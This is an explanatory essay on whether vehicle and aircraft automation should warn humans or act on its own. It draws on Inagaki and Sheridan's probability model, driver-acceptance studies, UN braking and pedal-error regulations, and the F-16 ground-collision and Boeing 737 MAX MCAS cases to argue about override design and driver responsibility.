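If, for example, the three probabilities are 0.95, 0.99 and 0.7, the warning prevents the crash with a probability of about 0.66, and automatic braking with a probability of about 0.94. In 1,000 such emergencies, there would be about 342 crashes with the warning and 60 with automatic braking. Better sensors can't close this gap, because even with perfect detection the warning would fail the 30% of the time that the driver doesn't respond.

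The model treats the two kinds of error as independent, so it multiplies the two detection probabilities. This assumption matters little for braking, since a car can easily detect whether the driver is pressing the brake pedal. Inagaki and Sheridan also make a more important assumption, that the machine brakes properly whenever it triggers braking, and the formula counts every such case as a crash prevented. But the road may be icy, or the obstacle may already be too close. If braking prevented the crash in only 80% of the cases where the machine triggered it, the result would fall from 0.94 to 0.75.

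The driver's 0.7 must also cover the whole response, including braking hard enough and soon enough. Automatic braking is then better whenever the machine is more likely to succeed after detecting the danger than the driver is after a warning. This is usually true when time is short, though neither has much chance of stopping the car in time for the tyre 30 metres ahead.

### The price of a false alarm

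A machine that can brake by itself may brake unnecessarily. In the model, false braking is as likely as a false warning because the same misjudgement triggers both. Their consequences differ, since needless braking may cause the vehicle behind to hit the car. Inagaki and Sheridan discuss this difference but don't weigh it against the crashes that automatic braking prevents.

The model can be extended to do so. Let r be the chance that the driver responds to a warning, and k the number of false alarms for each real emergency that the machine detects. Let C be the harm of a crash, B the harm of a false braking and W the harm of a false warning. For each emergency detected, automatic braking prevents 1 − r more crashes than a warning does, but adds k × (B − W) of harm from false alarms. It is therefore the better choice if:

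k < (1 − r) × C / (B − W)

The chance of detecting the driver's inaction cancels out because it affects real and false alarms equally. The table shows how many false alarms per detected emergency would be acceptable.

| Harm of a crash, compared with the extra harm of a false braking | Driver responds to 70% of warnings | Driver responds to 95% of warnings |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 3 | 0.5 |
| 100 times | 30 | 5 |
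| 1,000 times | 300 | 50 |

Emergencies are rare, so even a very accurate machine can exceed these limits. Suppose one situation in 100,000 is a real emergency with an inactive driver, and the machine detects 95% of these. If it wrongly classifies one in 10,000 safe situations as an emergency, it raises between 10 and 11 false alarms for each emergency it detects. If a crash is 100 times as harmful as braking unnecessarily, automatic braking is worthwhile for the driver who responds to 70% of warnings, but not for the one who responds to 95%.

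These inputs are invented, and in practice they affect each other. A driver who hears many false warnings may start to ignore them, which strengthens the case for automatic braking. But if the car often brakes for no reason, the driver may switch the system off, and then it prevents no crashes. The sum also leaves out who is harmed, since a false braking may injure someone in the car behind.

A machine can reduce false alarms by waiting for more evidence, but Inagaki and Sheridan note that waiting makes a warning less useful because the driver has less time to respond. With the earlier reaction times of 1.5 seconds for the driver and 0.3 for the machine, a machine that brakes by itself can wait 1.2 seconds longer than one that has to warn the driver. Letting a machine brake by itself can therefore make it less likely to intervene needlessly.

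### Should the driver be able to resist?

Drivers can also do something dangerous rather than fail to act, such as starting to change lanes without noticing a faster car coming up from behind. The machine can warn the driver, or it can resist the manoeuvre in one of two ways. Soft protection stiffens the steering wheel, but the driver can overpower it. Hard protection cancels the driver's steering, and the driver can't override it.

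The chances of preventing the crash have the same form as before:

hard protection = P(lane change detected) × P(danger detected)

soft protection = P(lane change detected) × P(danger detected) × P(driver gives up)

If each kind of detection succeeds with probability 0.95 and the driver gives up with probability 0.7, hard protection prevents 90% of the crashes and soft protection 63%. But detection is harder here than for braking, because to intervene early enough the machine may have to infer the driver's intention, for example from glances at the side mirror. Soft protection can also fail because the driver misjudges why the wheel has stiffened. Inagaki, Itoh and Nagai (2008), in *Driver Support Functions under Resource-Limited Situations*, found in a simulator that drivers' incorrect reasoning could make overridable interventions less effective.

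Hard protection causes more harm when the machine is wrong or detects only part of the problem. Inagaki's 2018 Japanese lecture note *機械はヒューマンエラー事故を防止できる？* ("Can machines prevent human-error accidents?") describes a fully loaded petrol tanker that brakes suddenly in front of a car. Even full braking can't prevent a collision. The driver might reasonably swerve and risk hitting a car in the next lane, but hard protection would keep them behind the tanker.

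HAVEit broke the consistency rule by letting drivers override the machine even in emergencies they were too slow to handle. Its designers did this because of the law, but an override also has a practical use. A driver who is too slow to start braking may still be in time to cancel false braking, because the braking lasts several seconds. Suppose a car travelling at 100 km/h brakes at 8 m/s² for an obstacle that doesn't exist. If the driver cancels the braking after 1.5 seconds, the car is still doing 57 km/h, which is much better than a standstill on a motorway. But if the obstacle is real and the machine started braking at the last moment, 48 metres away, cancelling after 1.5 seconds leaves the car 16 metres from it at 57 km/h.

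The override therefore limits the damage from a false alarm without preventing it, and a mistaken override can turn a near miss into a crash. Drivers may also override Level 3 cars when nothing is wrong. Muslim, Abe and colleagues (2024) simulated an automated car overtaking a parked vehicle with oncoming traffic, and warn that such unprompted interventions could make automated driving less safe.

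Designers can reduce mistaken overrides by requiring an action that people rarely take by accident. Ordinary pressure on the accelerator is a poor choice. Maurer, Erbach and colleagues, in *Designing a Guardian Angel*, had a simulated car brake and steer by itself to avoid a police car at a junction. Video showed that most of the drivers kept pressing the accelerator throughout the manoeuvre. They had just pulled away, so they probably weren't pressing it to overrule the car.

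### Which interventions drivers accept

*Adaptive Automation via Driver Behavior Monitoring* (Inagaki and Itoh, 2006) compared warnings with automatic action in two kinds of situation. Ten students drove a simulator at about 80 km/h while answering a simple sum every three seconds, which made them less aware of the traffic. In one situation, their lane was closed ahead, and a faster car approached in the blind spot just as they wanted to move over. The machine either gave a spoken warning or cancelled their steering. In the other, a car cut in and braked sharply, and the machine either warned the driver or braked. Each student faced each situation twice.

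| Support | Collisions during a lane change, out of 20 | Collisions with the car cutting in, out of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13 | 7 |
| Spoken warning | 1 | 2 |
| Automatic action | 3 | 0 |

Compared with the warning, the students found the blocked lane change significantly less acceptable and automatic braking about as acceptable. Inagaki and Sheridan suggest that people accept a machine that does what they failed to do, but may resent one that stops them from doing what they want.

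The explanation is plausible, but a study of ten students can't establish it. Blocking the lane change also led to slightly more collisions than the warning did, so the students may have disliked it partly because it worked less well. They all drove without support first, so practice may account for some of the improvement over that condition. Inagaki, Itoh and Nagai (2007) offer a slightly different explanation in *Support by Warning or by Action*. They report that participants accepted automatic intervention as long as it couldn't surprise them. In a later simulator experiment on blind-spot collisions, however, drivers accepted hard protection as readily as soft protection, and hard protection prevented more crashes.

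Drivers may be more willing to accept an intervention if they can see the reason for it. In *Subjective Acceptability of Canceling a Driver Steering Intervention during Emergency Manoeuvre*, Kuriyama, Homma and Kodaka (2024) cancelled drivers' steering while a simulated Level 3 car was braking in an emergency. When there was a vehicle alongside that the drivers might have hit by steering, 4 of 8 were satisfied with the system. When there was no vehicle alongside, 7 of 10 were dissatisfied.

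Maurer and colleagues found a similar contrast with 24 drivers. When the car intervened to avoid a police car, 23 of them said they would like such a system. Opinions were mixed when the car braked and turned sharply to stop drivers from missing their exit, and some drivers resisted with the steering wheel and pedals.

People's answers about authority also depend on how researchers ask. When the same 24 drivers answered a more abstract question, only 8 were willing to hand over control in critical situations. Only 2 said they would use the technology again after it had behaved erratically, and 14 said they wouldn't. The participants came from Bosch, which develops driver assistance systems, and from a nearby university. Nearly all of them described themselves as keen on technology, so other drivers might be even less forgiving.

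### What the law allows

The 1968 Vienna Convention on Road Traffic requires every driver to have the vehicle under control "in all circumstances". Inagaki and Sheridan point out that if this means the human must always be in control, a machine may not choose and carry out an action by itself.

Countries have since relaxed the Convention. Under an amendment that took effect in 2016, an assistance system complies if it meets international technical regulations, or if the driver can override it or switch it off, so an override is no longer always required. Under Article 34 bis, a later addition, a car meets the requirement to have a driver while it is using an automated system that complies with technical regulations and national law, according to the text in the UK government's *Proposal of Amendment to Article 1 and New Article 34 bis* (2021). The article applies only within the country whose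 rules the system meets. A United Nations treaty record dates its acceptance to January 2022.

The technical regulations still give the driver final authority over emergency braking. UN Regulation 131, which covers lorries and buses, allows the driver to override the system at any time by "a conscious action", such as steering or pressing the accelerator to the floor (text on EUR-Lex). Regulation 152 has the same provision for cars and vans (copy on MarkLines). Under both, false braking should not be common enough to encourage drivers to switch the system off.

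Regulation 157, which covers Level 3 motorway systems, gives the machine more authority. The system may reduce or suppress the effect of a driver's input if it detects that the input is about to cause a collision. So the law already permits a form of hard protection, but only while the car is driving itself.

The rule for emergency braking has a weakness, because it counts pressing the accelerator to the floor as a conscious override even when the driver has mistaken it for the brake. Older drivers in Japan are eight times as likely as other age groups to press the wrong pedal, according to UN News' *Road safety gets a boost with new UN fix for ‘pedal error’*. UN Regulation 175, in force since 23 June 2025 (United Nations, 2024), sets requirements for systems that deal with this mistake. If the driver suddenly accelerates towards a nearby obstacle, the system can warn the driver, cut the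 power or brake. According to EVKX's *Pedal Misapplication Prevention*, these systems deal with abnormal acceleration from low speed, and amendments adopted in 2025 extended the regulation to cars already creeping forward.

The two regulations therefore treat the same foot movement differently, one as a command and the other as an error. They rarely conflict directly, because emergency braking only has to work from 10 km/h upwards. But under both, the software has to infer the driver's intention and can get it wrong. For example, a driver trapped between the barriers of a level crossing may need to accelerate straight towards one of them. Officials discussed unwanted interventions at railway crossings and intersections in September 2026, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Acceleration Control for Pedal Error (GTR)* (2026).

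False emergency braking has also become a regulatory issue. At a UN meeting in September 2025, France reported that its authorities had received hundreds of complaints, and raised a fatal crash in Paris. A carmakers' representative replied that drivers can suppress unwanted braking by pressing the accelerator, and questioned whether the rules were the main cause of the crash, since the car was travelling at 140 km/h in the city (summarized in GlobalAutoRegs' *Improving AEBS Reliability* (2025)). A new working group is due to deliver a revised Regulation 152 by September 2028 and will look at ways to avoid false activation. A separate 2026 proposal, listed in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R152* (2026), would require two deliberate actions to switch off emergency braking through the stability control setting.

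The working group has also received Finnish data, recorded in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automatic Emergency Braking (AEBS2) reports to GRVA*, on 75 fatal crashes involving cars with emergency braking. The system started braking in only two of them, and in eight the driver's input prevented it from doing so. The sample leaves out every crash that the system prevented, and some of the eight drivers may have been trying to steer clear, so these figures don't show that the override does more harm than good. But the override clearly has a drawback, and regulators have little evidence on how often it helps.

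### An aircraft that waits and one that didn't

Fighter pilots sometimes fly into the ground because they faint in a hard turn, become disoriented or concentrate on a target too long. The US Air Force has been fitting F-16s with an automatic ground-collision avoidance system since 2014. The system continually predicts the aircraft's path and compares it with a stored map of the terrain. It also calculates whether the aircraft could still clear the ground by automatically rolling upright and pulling up hard. It takes over only when any further delay would make this escape fail.

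By design, the system intervenes only when the pilot has almost no time left to act. Fighter pilots fly low on purpose, so earlier interventions would often interrupt manoeuvres they had under control, and they would want to switch the system off. Waiting avoids most false alarms, and the system can wait because it doesn't have to allow time for a human to react. The pilot can still override it.

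In footage released in 2016, a student pilot faints in a turn and the F-16 goes into a steep dive. The system pulls the aircraft out while the instructor is shouting over the radio for the student to recover. A warning alone would have required the unconscious student to respond.

The aircraft case supports waiting until the last workable moment and then acting, but this is harder to apply to cars. The ground doesn't move, while a pedestrian may stop at the kerb, so the last workable moment is harder to calculate in traffic. A mistake is also more dangerous, because a car that brakes needlessly may have a lorry behind it. An F-16 that pulls up needlessly usually climbs into empty sky.

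The Boeing 737 MAX shows what can go wrong when a design relies on a human to correct the machine within seconds. Boeing added software called MCAS, which could push the nose down by moving the horizontal tail. It relied on a single sensor that measures the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. In October 2018 and March 2019, faulty readings led the software to push the nose down repeatedly, and two airliners crashed, killing 346 people.

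Formally, the pilots had final authority. They could counter the software with switches on the control column or cut power to the tail's motor. Boeing's safety case relied on them to recognize the fault and respond quickly. According to a 2020 report by the US House transportation committee, federal guidance assumed a response within four seconds, but one of Boeing's test pilots had taken more than ten seconds in a simulator in 2012 and had described the result as catastrophic.

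The test conditions were also too easy. The US National Transportation Safety Board reported in 2019 that Boeing had simulated the unwanted nose-down movement but not the sensor failure behind it. In the real flights, that failure also set off speed and altitude alerts and a stall warning that shook the control column. Boeing hadn't described MCAS in the pilots' manuals. On the first flight to crash, the crew countered the nose-down movement more than 20 times without identifying the cause.

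Inagaki and Sheridan's formula applies here with the roles reversed. The pilots could prevent the crash only if they noticed the fault, understood it and responded in time, and Boeing treated the probability that they would do all three as close to 1. The redesigned software compares two sensors, acts only once each time the readings indicate a problem, and can't move the tail further than the pilots can counter by pulling on the column. These changes reduce the machine's authority and give the pilots more time to act.

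The F-16 system takes over when the pilot can no longer act in time, whereas the original MCAS relied on pilots to correct it faster than Boeing had good reason to expect. Pilots could override the machine in both aircraft, so the ability to override doesn't explain the difference in outcome. A designer who relies on an override should have to show, with ordinary users and realistic distractions, that people can use it in time.

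### Responsibility without time

Inagaki and Sheridan argue that when a person has extremely little time to act, giving them full authority is not a good enough reason to hold them responsible for the system's safety. This applies to a crash in which the person was formally in charge but had no time to use that authority.

The same problem affects the Level 2 cars that are replacing Level 3. In *UN endorsement of new assisted driving rules opens door*, the European Transport Safety Council, which campaigns for safer roads, objects that the driver remains legally responsible for everything the car does, yet may have to intervene "in a split second" after a long period of monitoring. The new rules require drivers to stay visually engaged, but visual engagement wasn't enough on the Swedish test track.

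A fairer approach would hold people responsible for the choices they had time to make, as in the earlier case of the drunk driver. The driver who meets the loose tyre at 30 metres is not to blame for failing to brake, but may be to blame for following the lorry too closely, driving while exhausted or switching off the emergency braking. They are also responsible for deliberately overriding the car's braking if they had several seconds to see that it was correct.

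The designer had much more time than the driver. Whoever decided how quickly the human would have to respond should answer for that figure if most people can't meet it. Regulators share this responsibility if they accepted the figure without good evidence. Boeing's assumption about pilots is the clearest example, but a carmaker that relies on a distracted driver to catch a sudden steering error makes the same kind of assumption.

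This approach need not leave victims uncompensated when the driver had no time to act and the maker met every standard. An insurer can pay the victim first and then recover the money from whoever was at fault, if anyone was. One objection is that drivers will become careless if they know they won't be blamed for emergencies. Inagaki (2011), in *To What Extent May Assistance Systems Correct and Prevent ‘Erroneous’ Behaviour*, reports that Japanese authorities had a similar fear about automatic braking, and that carmakers there at first designed it only to reduce crash damage, not to prevent crashes. Inagaki doubts that drivers would rely on the system in this way. It acts rarely and for only a few seconds, so a driver gains almost nothing by depending on it and risks their life by doing so.

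It is also unfair for a carmaker to excuse a system's mistake by pointing to an override that the driver had no time to use. Suppose a car travelling at 100 km/h brakes hard for a shadow and a van hits it from behind. The driver could cancel the braking by pressing the accelerator, but a driver who needs 1.5 seconds to realize that the braking is a mistake can't do so until the car has lost 43 km/h, and by then the van may have hit it.
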